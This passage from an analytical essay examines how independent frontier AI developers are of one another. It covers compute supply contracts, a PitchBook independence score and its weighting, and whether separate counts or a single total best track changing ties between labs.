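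The most important missing facts are the error correlations of the five untested developers, which account for the whole gap between 2.1 and 5.8. They would also be the easiest to find, since anyone with access to the models could run the same test. By contrast, the operating count could rise from 5 to 9 only if four companies disclosed their supply contracts.

Two of the incentive entries depend more on the rule than on the facts. Google would pass if the limit were 15% instead of 5%, and SpaceXAI would pass if the rule covered only shares, not rent.

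### PitchBook's score for compute

PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, already scores one kind of independence. Its rating of AI businesses gives "computing independence" a weight of 15%. A company that owns all its infrastructure scores 10, and one that depends on a single provider with no alternative scores 1. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) gave xAI a 9 and both Anthropic and OpenAI a 5.

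The rating isn't much use for counting developers. It leaves out Google and Meta, because investors can't buy their AI businesses separately, and includes Databricks, which Rolfes describes as mainly a data infrastructure company. It also lets a company offset dependence with a higher score in another category. Gaining two points for the quality of revenue adds 0.5 to the total, which more than makes up for the 0.45 lost by scoring three points lower on compute.

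Anthropic's score for compute rose from 5 to 8 by June, after SpaceX's filing confirmed its contract with Anthropic. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, explains that a contracted cost is easier to analyse than a variable one. He also estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The deal gave a rival the power to take back a large part of Anthropic's compute. An investor may reasonably welcome predictable costs, but a measure of operating independence should have weighed that power against the benefit of having another supplier.

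Changing the weight doesn't fix this. When Rolfes raised it from 15% to 25%, xAI's total rose from 5.4 to 5.9 and Anthropic's fell from 7.4 to 7.1, but the ranking stayed the same.

### Should anyone use a single number?

A single total hides which kind of dependence matters. Two industries could both score 4, one because a government controls every lab and the other because all the models share the same blind spots. These problems need almost entirely different remedies, and new suppliers would help with neither. A total also needs weights, and there is no good way to decide how many points of shared ownership equal one shared supplier.

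This is a strong objection to adding up the four columns, but a weaker one to tracking four separate counts over time. Early in 2024, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for all its compute, and xAI earned no rent from Anthropic. If OpenAI could now survive losing Microsoft, the operating count has gained one developer since then. The incentive count has lost one, because SpaceX now collects rent from Anthropic. These changes call for different responses, but they would cancel out in a total.

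Counts can be compared over time only if the list, thresholds and tests stay the same, or if someone recalculates the old counts whenever they change. New disclosures can also be mistaken for changes in the ties between labs. Anthropic's prospectus replaced much of the guesswork about its ownership in October 2026, but its owners had held most of the rights it disclosed for some time. Publishing a range and marking each entry helps readers tell disclosures from real changes. New information about an existing tie should narrow the range, whereas a real change in the ties can move it outside its old limits.
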